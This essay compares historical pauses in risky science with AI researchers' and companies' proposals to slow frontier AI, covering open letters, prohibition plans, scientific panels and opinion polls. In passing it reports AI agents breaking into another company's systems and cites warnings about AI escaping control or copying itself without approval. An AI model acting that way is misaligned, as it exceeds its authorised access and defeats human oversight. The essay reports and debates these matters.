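Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at the Asilomar conference "were making public policy. And they were making it in private". He held his first hearings two months after the conference. Time's *Doomsday* quotes a critic who thought this was probably the first time "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". Time also reports that David Hogness, who ran some of the most disputed experiments, chaired the NIH subcommittee that drafted the guidelines. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a leading member of Science for the People, compared this to asking the chairman of General Motors to write the rules on safety belts.

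The argument moved to city councils, state legislatures and Congress. Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some experiments in 1976 while a board of ordinary residents examined them. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, which the governor vetoed in 1977 after furious lobbying by biologists. Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission like the ones that regulated atomic energy. It failed in a House committee, partly because two of the chairmen disliked each other.

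The most developed criticism came forty years later. In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who study science and democracy, argue that the scientists reduced a broad question to the one they knew best, accidental escape from a laboratory. The recommendations also came from the people who stood to gain most from being allowed to continue. When companies later planted genetically modified crops, much of the world fought over ecology, patents and farmers' livelihoods, which the 1975 meeting had prepared nobody for. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha concede that the organisers were right to see that society needed a way to govern genetic engineering, but object that too few kinds of people took part in the meeting.

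Berg replied in 2004 that those problems were still far off, while researchers were about to do the experiments. He credits the meeting with winning the public's trust, because the scientists with the most to lose had raised the alarm themselves and let reporters watch. He adds that researchers have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments with no documented harm to public health.

The safety record is impressive, but it is poor evidence that the process was sound. Fredrickson argues that nobody should use it to judge the conference, since the participants could not know how things would turn out. The same record can also support the complaint that the pause was unnecessary. Distillations, a history of science magazine, quotes Watson calling it "a silly emotional response". The claim about trust is weaker still. Newspapers printed alarming headlines after the conference, and an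 embargo on reporters kept the public from reading about the decision until the scientists had made it. Berg complained to a senator in 1977 that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". The pause and the containment rules worked, but the public's acceptance came after years of argument that Asilomar had not settled.

### The return to Asilomar in 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, organised the meeting with colleagues at Stanford and the Science History Institute. They invited many younger researchers and people from more countries, and added several subjects that the 1975 organisers had left out, including biological weapons and the release of engineered organisms into the environment.

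Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that participants spent the next three months writing and revising "entreaties", or short calls for action or discussion, rather than trying to reach one agreed statement. The organisers published 27 of them, each supported by at least a tenth of those attending. One condemns biological weapons, another proposes ways to judge the risks of releasing organisms, and a third suggests tiers of access to biological data for training AI. An entreaty could be published even if nine in ten participants were unpersuaded or indifferent. The result reflects the participants' disagreement, but it gives an agency like the NIH much less to adopt immediately than a single agreed statement would.

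Before the meeting had finished, civil society groups and academics issued an open statement disputing the democratic legitimacy of any proposals it might produce. *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), from GMWatch, a group that opposes genetically modified crops, reports the statement. Some participants had similar doubts. In WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan said that gathering experts in a room had been the right approach when very few people did this work, but that researchers should no longer be the only ones with a say.

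### The hydrogen bomb

A quarter of a century before Asilomar, another group of scientists considered whether a technology should go ahead, but it could only give advice. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee, which J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired, met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. Eight of its nine members attended, and they heard from the State Department, intelligence staff and the military. The meeting was secret, like nearly all of the debate that followed.

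The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that none of the eight members at its meeting would endorse an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. They thought that a concerted programme had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They were troubled that its explosive power had no upper limit. Once a designer could ignite the fuel, cheaply adding more would make the explosion as large as anyone could deliver. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the United States should never produce such a bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied American restraint to an international pledge. They expected that existing instruments would probably detect a test by another country.

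The majority also answered the argument that the Soviets might build the weapon first. They wrote that an American programme would not deter the Soviets, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviets ever used the weapon. The committee urged restraint only on this weapon, and in the same report it asked the commission to study ways of making more nuclear material and to speed up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

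The committee wanted the government to declassify enough to explain its position, and Fermi and Rabi wanted the president to tell the public why the programme was wrong. Both proposals count as informing the public on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, and nobody proposed asking the public before the decision was made.

The commission reported to the president that the question "cannot, of course, be finally resolved within the Commission", and on 31 January 1950, three months after the advice, Harry Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go on. The United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the laboratories that developed these weapons, judged the advice basically correct. It is much harder to say whether following it would have prevented a Soviet bomb,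 since both countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time.

### Heritable genome editing

Changes to the DNA of an egg, sperm or early embryo pass to the resulting child and that child's descendants. By 2015 a technique called CRISPR had made such changes cheap and fairly precise. *Limits of Responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2015) describes how a group of biologists and ethicists met in Napa, California, that January and in the spring called for a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. The group included Berg and David Baltimore, who had both helped organise the 1975 conference.

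The US National Academies, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences then convened an international summit in Washington that December. It was more open than Asilomar, with ethicists and social scientists on the programme and a public webcast. But the academies chose the speakers and the organising committee wrote the conclusions. Finneran (2019) notes that the summit was controversial before it opened.

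The committee concluded that laboratory research should continue, but that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate. The second condition resembles the public buy-in that campaigners now demand before anyone builds superintelligence. The committee did not define consensus, explain how to measure it or name a body that could decide when it had been reached. In 2017 a committee of the US academies concluded that clinical trials for serious diseases might be acceptable under strict oversight and with continuing public discussion, but it did not require public agreement before they began.

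In November 2018, just before a second summit, held in Hong Kong, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. The organisers condemned his work as irresponsible but also called for a pathway towards proper trials. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

After the births, there was still no agreement on who should decide. In 2019 Berg and seventeen other scientists and ethicists called for a fixed-term global moratorium, while the academies set up an international commission to work out the conditions for clinical use. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2019), in *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing*, objected that the academies' commission was premature and that it let one body set the agenda for countries that regulate science very differently.

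A third summit, in London in March 2023, concluded that heritable editing remained unacceptable for now. In May 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium on it. By the end of that year American start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing, so the pressure to abandon restraint now comes from investors as well as ambitious scientists.

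### Viruses made more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters of such work hope to learn which natural strains could cause a pandemic, while opponents fear that an accident could start one. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the heads of both teams, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this work. They ended it themselves about a year later, after judging that governments had had time to review their rules.

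In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House began the second pause by halting new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. A federal advisory board on biosecurity and the National Academies then deliberated, and the Academies held two public symposia. Scientists, ethicists and security specialists took part, members of the public could comment, and a contractor produced a long analysis of risks and benefits. The process did not cover research done without US federal funding, whether in the United States or abroad.

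The board advised in 2016 that only a small share of these experiments needed extra scrutiny, but that researchers should not do some studies at all because the possible benefits did not justify the risks. In December 2017 the health department adopted a procedure under which a panel of officials would review each proposal before the department funded it, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day.

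The pause held within its scope, although officials exempted some projects. The process later became less open. The department kept the panel's members and reasoning confidential, and the public learned from a 2019 report in the journal *Science* that the department had approved two bird flu projects. The dispute continues, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous work of this kind until officials had written a stricter policy.

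### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but all known organisms use the same forms. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, but nobody has built a mirror bacterium, which would consist entirely of them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They recommended that nobody create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt. They thought building one was at least ten years away.

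Some of the authors, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards mirror life themselves. The group wanted related research on mirror molecules to continue, because the body breaks these molecules down slowly, which may make them useful as drugs.

Adamala took the warning to the Asilomar anniversary two months later, and MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar* lists mirror life among the risks that the entreaties address. Conferences on the subject followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. These were mainly meetings of specialists, from ecology, immunology and security as well as synthetic biology. The public has had little part so far. The restraint is untested, because nobody has yet had the means to break it. Of the five groups, this one raised the alarm at the earliest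 stage of its technology's development, before researchers' careers and companies' products depended on going ahead.

### Why some pauses held

Scientists or funders can point to two fields where a pause held, recombinant DNA and flu research. In both, few laboratories could do the experiments, the people whose work had caused the alarm joined the pause, and the NIH paid for much of the research. Hardly any private money was at stake, and Berg doubts that the Asilomar model could succeed where economic self-interest is strong. The pauses were also limited to a few kinds of experiment, and the organisers planned from the start to review them.

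Restraint has been fragile where many people have the tools. He Jiankui could ignore the 2015 summit without anyone's agreement. Rice University describes a smaller example from the anniversary meeting. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect people out of its training data, but within a month of publication a user had added such data and put the altered model online.

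Scientists' advice against developing the hydrogen bomb failed even though very few people could work on it, one government paid for everything and no companies were competing to sell it. The government went ahead because it feared a rival. Having few practitioners and a shared funder is therefore not enough to secure a pause. The funder must also want the pause, or at least not badly want the result.

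Five cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. The conditions occurred together in both successful cases, so it is unclear whether the small number of laboratories or the NIH's money mattered more. The cases are also not independent, since the later organisers knew about Asilomar and some had been there. One case, mirror life, has not yet been tested. The evidence suggests that scientists find it easier to pause when they are few, share a funder and have no one racing them, but it does not show that a pause must fail without those conditions.

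Frontier AI only partly fits the description. Few companies can train the largest models, which should help. But they raise their own money, compete for customers and work in two countries whose governments each fear falling behind.

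## What AI scientists and company staff have said about slowing or stopping

No group of AI researchers has agreed on a pause like the one molecular biologists observed in 1974. Researchers and company staff have instead written open letters and essays, and they have disagreed about whom to ask. In March 2023 they asked the laboratories to stop, and in July 2026 they asked the US government to help make slowing down possible. By the end of November the head of Anthropic wanted legislation, while the heads of OpenAI wanted an agreement among companies.

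### The pause letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) the month OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model. The signatories called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and two of the field's most prominent researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

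The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked whether people should automate all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and whether anyone should build nonhuman minds that might eventually replace humans. It said that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", but it did not propose who should make them instead. It addressed its first request to the laboratories those leaders ran. It called for laboratories and independent experts to spend the pause writing shared safety rules, and for developers to work with policymakers on regulators, audits and liability. It did not include a step for asking the public.

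No leading laboratory paused. As TIME noted, the most powerful people in the industry had not signed. Two months later Altman, Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, did sign a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, which put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not commit them to any specific action. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) concluded that none of the early calls to slow down had "made the slightest difference", which is fair if judged by the pace at which the companies continued.

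Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable answer to the technical part of the letter, but its signatories also wanted time to set up regulators and liability rules, which legislators could have begun without better models to study. Amodei now makes a similar argument for pacing, which he expects to give society more time for public deliberation.

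### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, rather than a pause, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. More than 50,000 people soon signed, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton alongside Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates.

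Russell, who signed the statement, said it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, just a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description covers the condition about safety but leaves out the one about the public. Under the statement, the prohibition would stay if the public did not want a system, even if a company had convinced every scientist that it was safe. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, put more weight on consent. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK", he said, and pointed to a poll the institute had commissioned.

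Neither the statement nor the institute's announcement specifies how to measure scientific consensus or public buy-in. Public buy-in is the harder of the two to define, because it could mean a majority in a poll, a vote in a legislature or a referendum, in one country or in all of them. The organising committee of the 2015 genome editing summit also didn't specify how to measure the "broad societal consensus" it asked for.

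The vagueness of "strong public buy-in" helped the organisers collect signatures from people who agree on little else. It would be a serious flaw in a law, because whoever interpreted the phrase would in effect make the decision. An official who wanted superintelligence could find the condition met after one favourable poll, and an opponent could say for decades that support was not yet strong enough.

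The most detailed plan for such a prohibition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite the 2025 statement and describe what a prohibition could look like in practice:

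- The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, which is slightly less than developers used for several near-frontier models of 2025.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone holding more computing power than 16 high-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

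The coalition would also have to restrict some research, because better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. After four years, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would have needed 81 times as much computation at the start. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way to make a limit on computation last. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

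The plan gives much less detail on how the restrictions would end. It suggests that the coalition might lift them once alignment researchers had a record of success over many years, scientists agreed that the methods worked, and there were strong controls on misuse, but it leaves the specifics open. These conditions partly define scientific consensus. They don't include public buy-in, which distinguished the 2025 statement from an ordinary demand for safety, and the council running the agreement would begin with two members, the American and Chinese governments.

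Politicians have taken up the demand in different forms. Lord Hunt, a former British minister, repeated both conditions in early 2026 when he asked Britain to lead talks on a moratorium (Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). In September Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause other advanced development until Congress had passed comprehensive rules. A permanent ban needs no test for public buy-in, but if the public later changed its mind, it would have to persuade Congress to repeal the ban.

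The Future of Life Institute has also tried to widen the group calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups published in March 2026, repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. It also includes wider principles, such as keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies legally accountable. Its backers are mostly organisations rather than AI researchers, so it is better evidence of a political alliance than of expert opinion.

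### What the employees asked for in July 2026

Employees of the companies that earlier letters had tried to stop signed *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. They wrote that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that nothing guaranteed it. They reported that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and saw a real risk that capabilities would outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said industry, government and "society at large" might need the option to buy time, but competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

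The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its request is narrower than its title suggests, because it concerns the stage at which AI systems do the research themselves. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports 1,134 signatories at launch and 1,224 a day later. They included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. In a tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The percentages are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn and cover everyone from researchers to salespeople. Mowshowitz notes that the share among the best-known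 names was far higher, and that people from Musk's company were conspicuously absent.

The letter probably expressed a position that the companies and their staff shared, although its format suggests a staff protest. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it.

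Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, thought the signatories had understated the danger. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. If they disagreed like this about whether a bridge would collapse, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would look bad if they opened a joint statement with the prospect of better commutes. Mowshowitz agreed and wished the letter's opening sentence were stronger, but he thought the letter went about as far as it could without losing signatures.

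The letter mentions the public only as part of the society that may need more time. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, went further, writing that he strongly agreed with his company's statement that democratic processes, not individual laboratories, should settle the pace of progress. He wanted to begin with more disclosure about training and internal use, because the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions without the facts. Wolfe has a point, since outsiders can see little of the companies' decisions.

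Company staff had asked the government to make coordination possible. Within two months, in September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to start without the government and agree at once on a framework for pacing among themselves. In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

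### Who would set the limits

Amodei's September essay and the two essays that he and OpenAI's leaders published on 30 November give three different answers.

| | Amodei, September | Amodei, November | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Companies, then companies in democratic countries acting together, then governments | Legislators, with a government power to block models | The leading laboratories, by agreement |
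| What the limits cover | The rate of progress | Individual models and the industry's rate of progress | How far AI exceeds human ability |
| The public's part | A say in how people use AI, and more time to deliberate | Elected legislators and disclosure of serious incidents | A question to answer, with no procedure for answering it |

In September Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", but he did not offer society a say in whether companies should build it, or how fast.

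By November, Amodei had come to favor leaving most of the decision to the law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes his proposals. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would examine every frontier model. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wanted a defined procedure so that officials could not make these decisions arbitrarily or in secret, which is roughly what Anthropic had complained of in the June order against its models. The law would also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. The public would take part through its elected representatives, and none of the five principles provides for consulting people directly.

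Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which are separate claims. If a pause is infeasible because China would not join it, a vote in one country cannot change that. But the public might dispute whether a pause is undesirable, because that depends on how people weigh medical progress against danger. In his review of Amodei's essay, Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would want a pause that included every relevant party. Hassabis came closer to answering that question in January when, according to Hunt, he said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit.

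Altman had been more willing than Amodei to start without the government. In September, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI could start earning public confidence without an exemption from competition law or new legislation, and that it needed the government's help mainly with international coordination. He also admitted that the companies' older safety policies had concentrated on releasing finished models and neglected what happens during development. His November essay with Brockman follows the same approach. Laboratories would agree on shared standards, and a laboratory would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

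They propose basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A tester records the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next in a passage, then takes the geometric mean of these probabilities (for n words, the nth root of their product). Perplexity is one divided by that mean. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been guessing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

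Pachocki has conceded that the figure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The essay also does not specify what the first limit would be, who would check that laboratories complied or what would happen to one that did not.

Altman and Brockman write that, "ultimately", how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer". They want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which is a technical question for the laboratories. In his accompanying post, Altman says that society will have to decide "soon". The two seem to mean that companies should settle the early steps and the public should settle the final limit, through a process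 they leave open. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so they leave the public to decide how far development goes, assuming that it continues.

The essay gives governments no specific role in setting the limits, though Wolfe's account of OpenAI's position suggests that the company expects legislatures to decide. The question would also be difficult to put to voters in its present form, because someone would have to translate "how much smarter than people" into a perplexity figure, and today only the companies' own researchers could do that.

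### Karpf's objection and the best reply

Dave Karpf, who often analyzes the manifestos of technology executives, answered Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but argues that even a sincere company head cannot be relied on to act against his own company. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and argues that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also thinks that every part of the plan benefited Anthropic and that the company could revise any part that got in its way.

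Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors have an effect only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as Anthropic staff with the same skills, he argues, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If Anthropic's backers paid them properly, they would be no more independent than Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in fraud.

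The best reply has two parts. First, Amodei now agrees with much of the objection. He wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and asked for laws that would apply to his own firm. Second, the president had rejected a slowdown, and Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Until a legislature acts, only the companies can slow down, and a company that waited for a more legitimate authority to order a slowdown would keep going.

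This justifies Anthropic in delaying its own models but not in designing the rules, and the company's record since September counts against giving it that role. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy group, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals. But he notes that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has since promised to make strong legislation one of his top priorities and has opposed weakening state laws. Bullock sensibly proposes testing the company by writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it in public.

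Karpf would prefer regulators to use their powers more aggressively, so the public would take part only through the officials it elects. According to Infobae, Microsoft head Satya Nadella supported the slowdown on condition that no handful of organisations controlled the mechanism and that many countries and academic fields took part. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would have a citizens' assembly set the pace of development, independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

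### Scientific panels and what they may recommend

Open letters represent only the views of the people who sign them. Governments have also set up standing bodies to report what scientists in general know about AI, but have deliberately given those bodies no role in deciding whether to continue developing advanced AI.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio chairs it, around a hundred experts write it, and some 30 countries nominated members to its advisory panel. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The report summarises the evidence on what AI can do, the risks and the available safeguards, but it makes no policy recommendations, including on whether to stop AI development. Bengio has recommended stopping under his own name, by signing the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. Hunt cites the report's warning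 about AI systems escaping control as part of his case for a moratorium.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its remit excludes military uses. Under the resolution, the panel is to write a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", starting with one for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026. The panel can describe the effects of slowing down or report that experts disagree about the dangers, but recommending a stop would exceed its mandate.

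Since October 2023, senior scientists from China and Western countries, including Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, have met every several months to a year in the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued joint statements. No government appointed them. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Enforcing this would mean stopping some kinds of development. The dialogues show that Chinese and American scientists can agree on limits even when their governments do not, although the participants are self-selected and were already worried about the risks.

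The official panels may only describe the evidence, and there is a good reason for this: governments that disagree about policy would probably not have backed a panel that could tell them what to do. The panels could still usefully report whether scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely, which is the safety condition in the 2025 statement. Nobody has yet asked either panel to do this.

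### What researchers prefer when someone asks them all

Surveys include researchers who would not sign a letter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the largest survey to ask about pace, covering 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents chose the rate of progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress (5% much slower, 30% somewhat slower), 27% the current speed, and 38% faster progress (23% somewhat faster, 16% much faster).

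Scher and colleagues note that 38% of respondents to the same survey gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Many researchers evidently think the danger is real but that a slowdown is the wrong response, or at least not their preferred one.

The answers are a poor guide to current opinion. The researchers replied in late 2023, before AI systems did much AI research or broke into other companies' computers, and when "current speed" meant something much slower than it does today. Only about 15% of those invited took part. The question was also about what would make respondents optimistic, not whether they would support a government-enforced pause. Still, the survey is a useful check on the letters, because their signatories include many of the field's most eminent people, while the field as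 a whole was almost evenly split in 2023.

### Mathematicians and the use of their problems

AI companies have also drawn criticism from outside AI research. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, including Terence Tao, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies were using famous problems as a benchmark for their models, which they said harms mathematics. They argued that mathematicians want understanding, and that a solved problem is only a proxy for it.

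A company that proves a famous conjecture gets publicity. Mathematicians may get a correct proof that few of them yet understand, and they lose a problem that might have led to new ideas over many years of work. The company does not need mathematicians' permission, because anyone may work on an open problem.

That freedom is also the main difficulty with the complaint. Mathematicians do not own their conjectures, and many other people would be glad to have the answers. The 25 signatories are also exceptionally successful, and their interests may differ from those of a student or of an engineer who needs the result. They object as people affected by the technology, and unlike the biologists of 1974, they could not make their objection effective by stopping their own work.

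## Opinion polls on slowing or stopping AI

Opinion polls are usually the closest most people come to being consulted on the pace of AI development. Pollsters asked national samples of Americans about AI at least four times in September and October 2026. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and the heads of leading companies had called for slower development. In all four polls, more people were worried than enthusiastic, but the size of the majority depended heavily on the question.

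### How a poll reaches its number

A pollster questions a sample of perhaps one or two thousand people and uses their answers to estimate what the population thinks. How the pollster finds respondents matters more than how many there are. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, uses a panel that it recruits by random selection. YouGov relies mainly on people who have volunteered to take surveys, and picks a sample that resembles the country's population. For a December 2025 Fox News poll, pollsters chose names at random from a national voter file, so the results describe only registered voters.

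Some groups are more likely than others to answer polls, so pollsters weight the results, counting some people's answers more than others'. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of respondents, the pollster counts each young respondent as two people and each older one as about 0.89 of a person. If 65% of the young respondents and 55% of the older ones think AI is bad for society, the raw result is 56% and the weighted result is 57%.

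Weighting makes the estimate more representative but less precise, because it then leans harder on a few people's answers. The margin of error measures precision. If chance in choosing the sample were the only source of error, the poll's figure would fall within this margin of the true one about 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample the formula is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. The result is largest when p is one half, so pollsters usually publish the figure for that case.

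AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults in September 2026. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, but AP-NORC published a margin of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The difference comes from the weighting and the way AP-NORC builds its panel. Squaring the ratio of the two margins gives a "design effect" of about 1.87, which means the 2,140 respondents supplied roughly as much information as 1,140 people picked at random.

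Weighting also affects other pollsters' margins of error. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67, which widens the margin for its sample of 1,320 people from 2.7 points to about 3.5. CBS News (2026) gave a margin of 2.7 points for 2,064 adults in May and 2.5 points for 2,051 in September. The margin shrank despite the slightly smaller sample, presumably because the later sample needed less weighting.

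Even the wider margin covers only random sampling error. It doesn't account for people who refuse to answer or for how the question is worded, so a leading question has the same published margin as a fair one.

### Four polls in the autumn of 2026

CBS News describes the first of the four polls in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The Straits Times published Reuters' report on the second, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Labow summarises the third, by AP-NORC. ABC News ran the last with The Washington Post and Ipsos and reports it in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

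| Poll | Dates | Adults questioned | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | What to do about AI development | Slow it down; very few want a complete stop |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | The pace of AI development in the United States | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, about a quarter right |
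| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |

Most respondents to the CBS poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use models to harm others. But most also thought the United States needed to develop AI to compete, and had to do so faster than China. Someone can hold all these views at once, but a government trying to act on them would have to decide how much of its lead over China to risk, and the poll results are little help in making that decision.

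In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, a high figure for a technical subject. This suggests that most had heard of the issue before they were polled, but almost a third gave no opinion on whether a slowdown would be good or bad.

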